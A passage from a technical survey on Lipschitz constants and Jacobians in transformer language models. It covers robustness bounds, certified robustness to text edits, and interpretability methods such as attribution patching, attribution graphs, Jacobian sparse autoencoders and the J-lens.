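The problem comes from the attention scores, which are products of two token vectors, and from multiplying the attention weights by the tokens. Softmax is not the cause. *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its constant is 1/2, and measured values on attention scores come close to that limit, reaching 0.4999 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

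### Layer normalisation near zero variance

Transformers usually normalise each token's vector before attention. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. Without the learned scale, the spectral norm of its Jacobian is 1 divided by the standard deviation. If the entries are nearly equal, with a standard deviation of 0.001, layer normalisation can magnify small changes to the vector a thousandfold, and this factor grows without bound as the standard deviation approaches zero.

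Implementations of normalisation add a small number $\epsilon$ to the variance, which makes the operation Lipschitz. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) derives a bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For a common choice, $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the steepest slope is about 316. In a twelve-layer transformer with two normalisations per layer, this could multiply the layer-product bound by $316^{24} \approx 10^{60}$, even if no real activation has a variance near zero.

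Normalisation also makes attention easier to bound. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that every normalised vector lies on an ellipsoid whose size depends only on the learned scale. Attention's inputs are therefore bounded and its Lipschitz constant over them is finite, although the normalisation step itself is still steep.

### Replacing the unbounded parts

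Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a distance. In their version, with $d$ the dimension of one head,

$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W^\top x_i - W^\top x_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Tokens far from $x_i$ now receive exponentially little weight. With $W = 1$ and $d = 1$, the two distant tokens in the example above have weights of about $e^{-100}$ when $R = 10$, so they barely affect the derivative. The same matrix $W$ must transform both tokens, because the constant can again be infinite if the two matrices are independent. For fixed weights, the bound grows with the number of tokens $n$ roughly as $\sqrt{n}\log n$.

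LipsFormer, a vision transformer that Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, designed to train stably, has four changes:

- CenterNorm subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
- Attention uses queries, keys and values scaled to nearly unit length, so the scores can't grow with the inputs.
- Each block's output is multiplied by a small factor, initially about 0.1, before the network adds it to the residual stream.
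- The weight matrices start with controlled spectral norms.

One LipsFormer model reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet without learning-rate warmup. But Qi and colleagues enforced the bound only at initialisation, so the weights could grow freely during training. Their attention bound also contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and grows with the square of the number of tokens. The design is evidence that Lipschitz components help training, but it doesn't provide a useful certificate for the trained model.

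### Bounds over a region of inputs

Another option is to keep ordinary attention and bound it only where its inputs can lie. If every token vector has length at most $R$, Castin and colleagues prove that the constant is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

For fixed $R$, this grows as $\sqrt{n}$. Some inputs produce that growth over realistic lengths, so no bound of this kind can grow more slowly. These inputs have one token set apart from a cluster of all the others.

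Sensitivity usually grows more slowly with length on ordinary text. Castin and colleagues measured local constants of attention layers in GPT-2 and BERT, another early language model, on extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. The constants grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, so a text 16 times longer doubled the sensitivity, whereas on their constructed inputs it quadrupled. The pretrained GPT-2 was an exception. Its constants sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt{n}$, seemingly because its normalised vectors also change in size with the length of the text.

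Varying input length makes Lipschitz bounds harder to use in language models. Dividing an attention layer's output by its bound makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, which is reasonable for a vision transformer that always receives the same number of image patches. In a language model, the bound would have to hold for every text length, and dividing by it would shrink the layer's output to almost nothing on short texts. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that work on certified robustness for transformers has been mostly in vision, and input length may be part of the reason.

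The bound in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) also uses the attention weights at the given input. It depends on the spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian, which the paper shows is at most $p_1(1-p_1+p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights in a row of the attention pattern. This expression is 0.5 for an even split between two tokens, about 0.02 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.01 for equal weights on 100 tokens. A head can therefore be most sensitive when its attention is split between two tokens, and much less sensitive when it attends firmly to one or evenly to many.

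On ViT-L, a large vision transformer, this estimate of the softmax norm was only 3.5% too high on average, and the resulting attention bound was tighter than earlier ones in every head and layer. The bound connects sensitivity to attention patterns, which interpretability researchers already inspect. But it bounds the Jacobian at only one input, and the attention pattern can change within the ball that a certificate must cover.

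Yudin and colleagues also trained a smaller vision transformer with a penalty on this quantity. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under an attack that could change each colour value by up to 4/255 rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. A stronger attack method, limited to changes half as large, still reduced accuracy to 3.6%.

### Enforcing a bound throughout training

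In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models whose Lipschitz bound holds at every training step. They measure a vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries and a text by the largest RMS among its token vectors, so their constants aren't directly comparable with the Euclidean ones in the previous section.

Their first change is to the residual connections. An ordinary connection computes $x + \mathrm{block}(x)$, which can double the constant even if the block is 1-Lipschitz. They use a weighted average instead,

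$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)x + \tfrac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

with $N$ the number of connections, which stays 1-Lipschitz if the block is. They also divide attention scores by the head dimension $d$ rather than by $\sqrt{d}$, remove layer normalisation, and cap the size of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. From the embedding cap and the weight norms, they compute how large the activations can become at each layer. That limits the inputs to attention, which then has a finite constant, and they combine the constants layer by layer.

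The weight norms have to stay small during training, and the choice of optimiser affects whether they do. AdamW, the standard choice, doesn't limit the spectral norm of an update. Muon makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, so the update's spectral norm is at most the learning rate $\eta$. Weight decay, which multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda\eta$ at every step, then strictly caps their norm. A matrix of norm $w$ has norm at most $(1-\lambda\eta)w + \eta$ after the step, and this equals $w$ when $w = 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a matrix that starts with a norm below 10 can't exceed 10.

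Spectral normalization, described earlier, shrinks all the singular values to limit the largest. Newhouse and colleagues add a method called spectral soft cap, which mainly shrinks the large ones. It applies $x - \alpha x^3$ and then $x + \alpha x^3$ to every singular value, using only matrix multiplications. For $\alpha = 0.1$, a singular value of 2 falls to about 1.37, while a value of 0.1 barely changes. They prove that, because Muon limits the size of each update, a suitable $\alpha$ keeps the spectral norm below any chosen cap. Across 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and small transformers, Muon gave lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

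A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next token in Shakespeare's text correctly 60% of the time. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. This is a good result for such a small bound, but the task is easy and the network has only three layers.

The results on internet text, with 145 million parameters, are much less encouraging. The baseline is a heavily optimised reproduction of GPT-2.

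| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| Weight norms up to 8, soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| LipsFormer design | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |

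The model with a bound of 10 has a loss of 5.05, which corresponds to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens. The baseline has a loss of 3.28, which corresponds to about 27 tokens. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to relax the weight norms until the bound reached $10^{264}$ and train on four times as many tokens. With that bound, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of roughly $10^{-263}$, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

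### Large bounds and actual sensitivity

The model may be far less sensitive than its bound of $10^{264}$ allows, because the layer-by-layer calculation is loose for the same reason as the layer product and also assumes the largest possible activations at every layer. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation entry in this model was 160, about 900 times smaller than in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. This evidence is indirect, because a network with small activations can still have large derivatives. Sampling Jacobian norms, as Khromov and Singh did for image classifiers, would be a more direct check.

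The weight constraints let the models train stably without layer normalisation and two other common stabilisers, whereas the same architecture diverged without the constraints. Removing layer normalisation could help interpretability, since researchers who trace how components contribute to an output often have to treat its division step as fixed. But Newhouse and colleagues measured activation sizes and accuracy, and did not test whether features or circuits became easier to find.

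In *Fitting Is Not Enough*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) computed the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to each token's embedding in a larger model, the open 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-7B. The gradient's length was below 0.02 for nearly all tokens, but a few tokens had much larger values and determined the sampled maximum. To first order, a gradient of length 0.02 means that moving an embedding by 0.1 changes the loss by at most 0.002.

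The largest sampled gradient is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The loss is a single number that can stay nearly flat while scores for other tokens change, so these gradients may understate the sensitivity of the full output. Averaging the gradients over tokens would hide the outliers and make LLaMA-2-7B look uniformly smooth, but a certificate would have to cover the tokens with the largest gradients.

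Xu and colleagues then quantised the model, which means they compressed it by storing its weights in fewer bits. At 3 bits, the gradients rose noticeably but the loss barely changed. Two versions of a model can therefore be almost equally accurate but differ in sensitivity, so a bound or Jacobian computed for the original may not hold for the compressed version that people run.

Other researchers limit sensitivity to improve learning, which doesn't require a certificate or a tight bound. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), for example, reports that an optimiser designed around a Lipschitz constraint helps language models learn "impossible languages", artificial languages with rules unlike those of human ones.

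### Changing an embedding and changing a word

All these bounds concern changes to vectors, but editing a prompt changes its words. A language model looks up each token's embedding in a table, so only isolated points in embedding space correspond to text. If a certificate covers every point within distance $r$ of a token's embedding, but the nearest other token's embedding is farther away than $r$, the certificate doesn't cover replacing that token with any other.

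The choice of norm matters when several tokens are replaced at once. Replacing $k$ tokens, each with one at distance $s$, is a perturbation of Euclidean length $s\sqrt{k}$. Newhouse and colleagues use a norm that takes the largest change at any position, so in their norm the same perturbation has size $s$ for any $k$. A certificate in that norm would therefore cover replacing every token with a sufficiently close one.

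Even their bound of 10 gives very small certified radii. RMS size averages over the vocabulary, so one token's score can change a lot while the average stays small. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as in GPT-2, an output change of RMS size $c$ can alter the gap between two scores by up to $\sqrt{2\times 50{,}000}\,c \approx 316c$. A perturbation of size $r$ could then close a gap of up to $3{,}160r$, so a margin of 5 certifies a radius of about 0.0016. The embeddings have RMS size up to 1, so a ball that small is unlikely to contain another token's embedding.

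Insertions and deletions don't fit this framework, because they change the number of tokens and shift the later ones. A single typo can do the same by splitting one token into several. Most points in an embedding ball also correspond to no text, so an attack there may succeed even if no edit to the words would. Such points still matter for interpretability, since researchers often alter hidden vectors directly. Certificates also exist for GPT-2's attention patterns, which are internal to the model.

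Guarantees about edits need a distance between texts, such as Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, derived the first Lipschitz constant for this distance and trained text classifiers to have a constant of 1. As with images, one run of the network then gives the certified radius. On AG-News, a benchmark of news articles sorted by topic, their method verified 38.8% of test articles as correctly classified under any one-character edit and 13.9% under any two. It was about 10,000 times faster than earlier verifiers, but it applies to convolutional networks, which have no attention.

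Randomized smoothing has no such restriction. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses it to certify text classifiers within a given edit distance, and proves that, for a fixed number of edits, its certificate is weakest when all of them are substitutions. The guarantee covers a single label, so guaranteeing that a language model's whole reply stayed the same after an edit to the prompt would require a certificate for every token in the reply.

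## What does the Jacobian at one input show about a model's computation?

The bounds in the previous section are loose because they have to cover every input in a region. Interpretability researchers usually want to explain what a model did on one prompt, where software can compute the derivative exactly. The difficulty is knowing how far from that prompt the derivative still describes the model. Some methods also alter the derivative, so it no longer measures sensitivity.

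The oldest of these methods is the saliency map. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) traces it to Karen Simonyan and colleagues' work on image classifiers. The map shows the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each pixel, which is one row of the network's Jacobian. Computing it takes one backward pass, which applies the chain rule through the network in reverse. The maps are often noisy. SmoothGrad averages them over copies of the image with added random noise, Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight line from a blank input to the real one, and other researchers regularise the network itself to try to make the maps cleaner.

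### Attribution patching and its error

Researchers use activation patching to find out which internal components matter. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much the output changes. In a common test, the first prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The second prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". If copying one attention head's output makes "Mary" more likely relative to "John", that head probably carries information about who gave the bag.

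Every copied activation needs its own run. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each of them at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, replaced these runs with a linear estimate. Let $M(a)$ be the measured output as a function of the activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the two runs' activations. Then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

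Two forward passes supply every $\delta$ and one backward pass supplies every gradient, which in this example takes about 30,000 times less computation.

The error depends on how much the gradient changes between $a$ and $a+\delta$. Suppose the gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$ along the line between them. A fraction $t$ of the way along, it has changed by at most $Lt\|\delta\|$, so the total error is at most

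$$\int_0^1 L\,t\,\|\delta\|^2\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}L\|\delta\|^2.$$

If the activation is a single number, the gradient is 2, the distance is 3 and $L = 0.5$, the estimate is $2\times 3 = 6$ and the error is at most $\tfrac12\times 0.5\times 9 = 2.25$. The true effect therefore lies between 3.75 and 8.25. The estimate grows in proportion to the distance, but the error bound grows with the square of the distance. Both equal 16 at a distance of 8, and beyond that the bound doesn't guarantee the sign of the effect.

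This $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes, whereas the constants in robustness certificates limit the gradient itself. If the output is a steep linear function of the activation, the model is very sensitive to that activation, but attribution patching is still exact. ReLU can make the gradient jump, and then no finite $L$ exists. In the toy network at $(1,-1)$, for example, attribution patching estimates that changing the second input to 1 has no effect, but the change widens the gap between the two scores by 5.

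Nanda reported that the estimates were decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for whole residual-stream vectors, where $\delta$ is large. He proposed using the method to find candidates, which researchers would then check by real patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak match between estimated and measured effects for connections between components ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about twice as large as the measured effects. For one outlying connection, the measured effect levelled off as the activation moved from one value to the other, so the initial slope overstated it. Underestimates are worse for a search, because they hide important components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that cause underestimates, changed the method to address both, and gave a way to bound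 the probability that it still misses important components.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into a curvature term, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and a remainder that shrinks with $\|\delta\|^3$. They add the curvature term to the estimate, using a second backward pass to get $H\delta$ without computing all of $H$. In the numerical example, the second derivative is a constant 0.5, so the curvature term is 2.25 and the corrected estimate of 8.25 is exact. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes mostly from the layers after the component. The curvature of the component's own nonlinearity was almost uncorrelated with the curvature term, and correcting the estimate with it instead gave errors above 750%.

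The table gives the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step version recomputes the gradient and curvature at five points along the line. In the indirect-object task, the model completes sentences like the one about John and Mary.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature term | With curvature term, five steps |
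|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well on the indirect-object task except in Pythia-410M, where the swaps were so large that a single step overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, the estimates remain poor even after five steps. These errors can change which components a researcher includes in a circuit. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, and 12th after the correction.

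The remainder also has an upper bound, which depends on how fast the second derivatives change. Zhang and Wang estimated this rate by sampling three points on each line. The resulting bound held for 82% of the component-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. A valid bound would have held for all of them, so this is a useful diagnostic but not a certificate. (Khromov and Singh's sampled Jacobian norms have the same weakness.)

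Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the error either, because the estimate for a given component tends to err in the same direction each time. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured the true effects on a few prompts and used the average errors there to correct the averages on new prompts. This cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion. Within a single prompt, a similar correction learned from a sample of components gave at most 26% less error than using the same computation to check the largest estimates.

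### Frozen nonlinearities in attribution graphs

Attribution patching uses the model's true gradient. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses a modified one to draw attribution graphs, which trace how features on one prompt combine to produce the output. The method first replaces the model's MLPs, the layers that process each token position separately, with a transcoder. This network is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs through a large set of sparsely active features. The replacement alone is a rough approximation. In an 18-layer model, the version with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. For each prompt studied, the method therefore adds back the transcoder's errors, so that the activations and outputs match the original model's exactly.

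They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation layers, which means treating the values from that prompt as constants. Each feature's input is then a linear function of the earlier features' activations. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it, with the frozen parts held constant. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph divides that input among its sources with nothing left over. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

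One graph traces how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three main paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for the first letter of each word to a feature for producing "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out because the attention pattern is frozen. The graph shows what information attention moves between positions, but not why attention moves it.

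Freezing the attention pattern can leave out most of the derivative. In the three-token example from the previous section, the derivative is $(1+2R^2)/3$, and only 1/3 comes from averaging the tokens with fixed weights. The remaining $2R^2/3$ comes from changes in the weights, and this term prevents a global Lipschitz bound on attention. At $R = 10$, freezing the pattern reduces the derivative from 67 to 1/3.

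The exact match on one prompt also doesn't show that the graph and the model use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the relation to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but becomes less accurate away from it. To check a graph, they changed a feature's strength in the original model and observed whether later features responded as the graph predicted. The responses generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later explained attention patterns in terms of features and added this information to the graphs.

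### A whole model as one linear map

James Golden, in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies freezing to the whole of an unmodified language model. He freezes the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and one factor of each activation function. Swish, for example, is $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, and he treats $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ as a constant. Many open models have linear layers with no added constants, so after freezing only matrix multiplications remain, and the output vector is

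$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. Golden calls the matrices $J_i^{+}$ the detached Jacobian. In 32-bit arithmetic, this sum reproduced the outputs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the embeddings did not reproduce them.

The detached Jacobian accounts for a model's output at one input, but it doesn't measure how the output would change if the input changed. For example, $x^2$ can be written as $x\cdot x$. Freezing one factor at $x = 3$ gives the function $3x$, which has slope 3 and gives the correct output at that input, 9. The true derivative there is 6, and multiplying it by 3 gives 18, twice the output. But if $x$ rises to 3.1, the true output is 9.61. The derivative gives an estimate of $9 + 6\times 0.1 = 9.6$, while the frozen function gives only 9.3. The largest singular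 value of the detached Jacobian is therefore not a local Lipschitz constant and could not support a certificate.

The choice of what to freeze also affects the explanation. Suppose an output is the product of two quantities, $u = 2$ and $v = 5$. Freezing $u$ attributes the whole output of 10 to $v$, and freezing $v$ attributes it all to $u$. Both reproduce the output exactly. SwiGLU, the activation function in Llama models, multiplies two quantities in this way, and Golden freezes one of them. Reproducing one output is a weak test, since infinitely many matrices map a given input vector to a given output vector. The detached Jacobian is more informative than an arbitrary matrix that passes this test because it is a product of the model's weights and the frozen values.

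Golden decomposed the matrices into singular directions and looked up the tokens nearest to each. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions decoded to candidate next words such as "most" and "one". The leading input directions decoded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to other words with no clear connection to the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, which predicts "Golden", the directions at early layers were unintelligible. Those at middle layers decoded to "bridge" and its variants, then to places around San Francisco, and later to "Golden".

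A few directions dominate each matrix. Golden measures this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. The matrix $A$ from the first section has a stable rank of $50/45 \approx 1.11$, close to the minimum of 1. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the embeddings to each layer's output fell steadily with depth.

The decoded words suggest a plausible interpretation, but they come from one prompt, and a reader has to pick out the relevant ones. A steering experiment gives some further evidence that the matrices carry meaning. Golden took the detached Jacobian at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. He reports one example for each of three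 models and calls them pilot results.

The detached Jacobian is nearly exact only at the prompt where he computed it, and he notes that it changes greatly a short distance away. He considers this less of a problem for language models because real text reaches only isolated points in embedding space. Each prompt still has its own matrices, whereas the J-lens averages a Jacobian over many prompts.

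### Sensitivity to each token in a prompt

Jacobian Scopes use the true derivative. Let $J_t$ be the Jacobian of the model's final hidden vector with respect to the embedding of token $t$, and let $v$ be a direction in the final hidden space. The token's influence is

$$\|v^\top J_t\|.$$

This influence is, to first order, the furthest that a unit step in the embedding could move the final vector along $v$. If $J_t$ were the matrix $A$, the influence on the first output would be the length of $(3,0)$, or 3, and on the second the length of $(4,5)$, about 6.40. One backward pass gives the influence of every token in the prompt.

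Liu and colleagues propose three choices of $v$:

- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the score of one chosen word.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to the final vector alters the whole probability distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector itself, because its length controls how sharply the distribution peaks.

Fisher Scope suits translation, where several next words may be acceptable. When Llama 3.2 3B translated Dante's "mondo" as "world", the influence came from "mondo" alone, but for a clause with no word-for-word equivalent, it came from several source words. When Llama 3.2 1B continued a chaotic series of numbers, Temperature Scope located the influential tokens in earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. On random walks, recent numbers had more influence.

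Liu and colleagues tested whether these local scores identify tokens that matter by replacing the 5%, 10% or 20% highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measuring how much the probability of the correct word fell. They tested six models on two datasets, and the best Scope beat the best established method by a statistically significant amount in ten of the twelve combinations. Integrated Gradients won in one of the other two, and the result in the last was inconclusive.

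The gains were often small. On one dataset with Llama 3.2 1B, the best Scope scored $-1.32$, where lower is better, compared with $-1.28$ for the gradient multiplied by the input and $-0.26$ for removing random tokens. Picking the best of three Scopes also slightly favors them over the shorter list of alternatives. The result still matters because setting an embedding to zero is a large change, and a derivative only describes small ones. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the scores don't identify which components carry the influence. Early tokens can also score highly just because many heads attend to the start of a text by default.

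Researchers can also split a Jacobian at the hidden layers to score a model's components. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, rates each neuron by how strongly the input moves it and how strongly it moves the output. His examples have only four and six hidden neurons, but they illustrate how these ratings depend on the input. At inputs where an activation function flattened out, the affected neurons hardly responded, and different neurons became the most important.

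### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

An ordinary SAE breaks one layer's activations into latents but doesn't show how the model computes one set of latents from another. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trains two SAEs together, one on the input $x$ of an MLP and one on its output $y$. The function from input latents to output latents decodes the input latents into an activation, applies the MLP, and encodes the result. Its Jacobian has one entry for each pair of input and output latents, giving the rate at which the output latent changes with the input latent. If most entries are close to zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents, so a person might be able to understand how it is computed.

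The training loss is

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \|y-\hat y\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|,$$

where $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ are the two reconstructions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, the method trains two ordinary SAEs.

The full Jacobian would be too large to compute. With 32,000 latents on each side, it has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But each SAE keeps only its $k$ largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. The function from latents to latents begins by applying the same rule, so a small change to an inactive input latent has no effect. Inactive output latents also stay at zero under small changes. Therefore, only the $k\times k$ entries between active latents can be nonzero, or 1,024 entries for $k = 32$.

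For the older style of MLP that Farnik and colleagues studied, these entries have a simple formula,

$$J = \left(W_y^{\mathrm{enc}}W_2\right)\,\phi'(z)\,\left(W_1W_x^{\mathrm{dec}}\right).$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's weights, $\phi'(z)$ is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of its activation function, and the encoder and decoder matrices contain only the active latents. The formula gives zero for every inactive latent by construction, so it can't show what would happen if a different text activated that latent. On the smallest model, training a pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE.

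At a moderate $\lambda$, the Jacobian had far fewer large entries than with ordinary SAEs, while reconstruction quality fell only slightly and automated interpretability scores stayed about the same. In one strongly connected pair in Pythia-410M, a small open language model, the input and output latents were both active just before the "'t" in contractions such as "didn't" and "couldn't". Farnik and colleagues could generally interpret the strongest pairs, but they consider interpreting a pair properly a subtle problem and leave it open.

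They also trained the SAEs on models whose weights they had reset to random values. This control matters because Heap and colleagues had found that ordinary SAEs get roughly equal interpretability scores on trained and random models. The Jacobians, by contrast, were substantially sparser in trained models, even with ordinary SAEs, and adding the penalty increased sparsity much more in trained models than in random ones. The sparsity therefore reflects something the models learned, although the comparison doesn't validate any particular connection.

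A Jacobian entry near zero shows only that small changes to the input latent barely affect the output latent, so Farnik and colleagues tested larger changes. They subtracted 1 from an input latent, where the median active value was 2.5, and compared the change in the output latent with the Jacobian entry. The two nearly matched for 97.7% of pairs. In most of the other pairs, the entry was near zero but the output latent changed a lot, typically because it fell below its threshold and switched off. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, 88% had a linear relation over the latents' normal range. The linear approximation is much more accurate here than in attribution patching across many layers, probably because the function contains only one MLP. The tests changed one latent at a time, so they don't show how the function responds when several change together. The method handles only a single MLP layer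 and no attention.

### A sparse Jacobian and a small one

The penalty sums the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, so dictionaries could reduce it by shrinking every entry without making the Jacobian any sparser. A two-by-two example shows the difference between shrinking the entries and making the Jacobian sparser.

| Jacobian | Sum of absolute entries | Largest entry | Spectral norm | Nonzero entries |
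|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four entries 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| All four entries 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| One entry 2, the rest 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The penalty is the same for the last two matrices. Farnik and colleagues mainly measure sparsity by counting the entries above a small threshold, but this count can also fall when all of a Jacobian's entries shrink. They therefore compared several norms of the entries. Uniform shrinkage would lower all the norms at about the same rate, whereas greater sparsity would lower the sum of absolute entries and leave norms that depend on the largest entries roughly unchanged. The Jacobians shrank slightly, but most of the change was in sparsity.

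The matrix with a single nonzero entry of 2 is the same linear map as the matrix of ones, written in terms of the two diagonals $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Jacobian SAEs are trained to find this kind of description, although their dictionary directions overlap, unlike the perpendicular diagonals. The training changes only the dictionaries, so the language model stays exactly as sensitive as before. Halving every entry of the matrix of ones gives a different, less sensitive map in which each output still depends on each input. A robustness researcher wants this kind of change, but it doesn't make the dependencies easier to read.

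## What do Jacobians averaged over many inputs show?

Researchers can average Jacobians over many prompts to get one matrix per layer, which describes what a change to an activation does on average. Effects that reverse from one input to another cancel in this average. Squaring each Jacobian before averaging keeps those effects but doesn't show which outputs they change. Both averages give lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

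### The Jacobian lens, step by step

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). It refines the logit lens, an older method that reads a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer. The logit lens multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which normally turns the final residual-stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This works near the output but often gives nonsense in earlier layers, where the model represents information along different directions. The J-lens therefore translates the activation into the last layer's directions before applying $W_U$.

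1. Take the residual-stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the final vector $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ at the same position or a later one. Compute the Jacobian of the second with respect to the first.
2. Average these Jacobians over both positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

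3. To read a new activation $h_\ell$, compute $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$, where norm is the model's own final normalisation, and sort the tokens by score.

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. *J-Space* (2026) compares the J-lens with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

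Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token. Researchers can use these directions, called J-lens vectors, to read or change an activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 of them are typically active at once in the middle layers. Together, these account for at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions would explain.

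### Swapping the words that the lens reads out

In the main intervention, the researchers swap an activation's coordinates along two J-lens vectors and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers swap "spider" and "ant", it answers "6", although neither word appears in the prompt or the output. Across 50 prompts that need an unstated intermediate step like this one, swaps produced the answer that fits the new intermediate step in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

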